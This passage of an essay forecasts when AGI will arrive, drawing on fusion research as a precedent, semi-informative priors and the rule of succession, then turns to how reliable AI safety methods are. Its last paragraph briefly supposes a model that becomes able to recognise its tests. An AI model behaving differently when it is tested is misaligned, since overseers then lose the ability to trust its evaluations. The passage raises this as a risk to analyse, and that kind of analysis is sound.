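Fusion is only one precedent. DeepMind's researchers mention the opposite one. Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", and within days Leo Szilard had thought of the chain reaction. Davidson (2021), in *Report on semi-informative priors*, tried to avoid picking a single case by considering the whole class of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/X, then after t years of failure the chance of success within the next r years is about

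r/(X + t + r)

With X = 0, this is the formula behind Turchi's rule. Davidson counted from 1956 and estimated a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2100, within a range of 5 to 35 per cent. Setting X to about 250 reproduces his 20 per cent estimate. Calculated from today, the same X gives about a 4 per cent chance of AGI by 2040, compared with 17 per cent under Turchi's rule. Such estimates use no evidence about AI except that AGI has not arrived, so they deserve little weight compared with measurements of what current models can do.

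Fusion's surprises were good as often as bad, so they are a reason to widen the range of AI forecasts but not to move every date later. For a date as close as 2027, the range should widen mostly toward later dates, because a good surprise can bring AGI forward by only a few months and a bad one could delay it by years.

AI's own record gives a rough size for the correction. In the four years since late 2022, one obstacle, the stall in OpenAI's pretraining, held up a leading developer for more than a year. At one such obstacle every four years, the chance of another between November 2026 and the end of 2027 is about a quarter. The middle of Lifland and colleagues' range is a 50 per cent chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028. If any such obstacle would delay that AI past the deadline, the chance falls to about 38 per cent. The argument can't justify a larger cut than this, because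 reinforcement learning made up for much of the last stall and the trends that forecasters extend already include that stall. A cut from 50 to about 45 per cent is reasonable, with perhaps a 5 per cent chance set aside for an obstacle that takes a decade to overcome, as the worst ones in fusion did.

Forecasts of when AI will affect medicine or employment need a larger correction. Todd's factor of one to three is a better basis for it than the fusion record, because it comes from AI companies' own promises and a forecaster can apply it directly.

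The fusion record should change views of AI safety more than it changes forecast dates. If a method has worked on ten successive models, the rule of succession puts the chance that it fails on the next one at one in twelve. That is a fair starting point when the next model is slightly larger and trained in the same way. It is too low when conditions change, for instance when AI systems start to do most of the research or a model becomes able to recognise its tests. Three of fusion's six moves into new conditions brought bad news, which suggests a chance of about one in two. Six cases can only narrow that to between about one in eight and seven in eight, but even the lowest figure is far too high if developers could not repair the failure afterwards.
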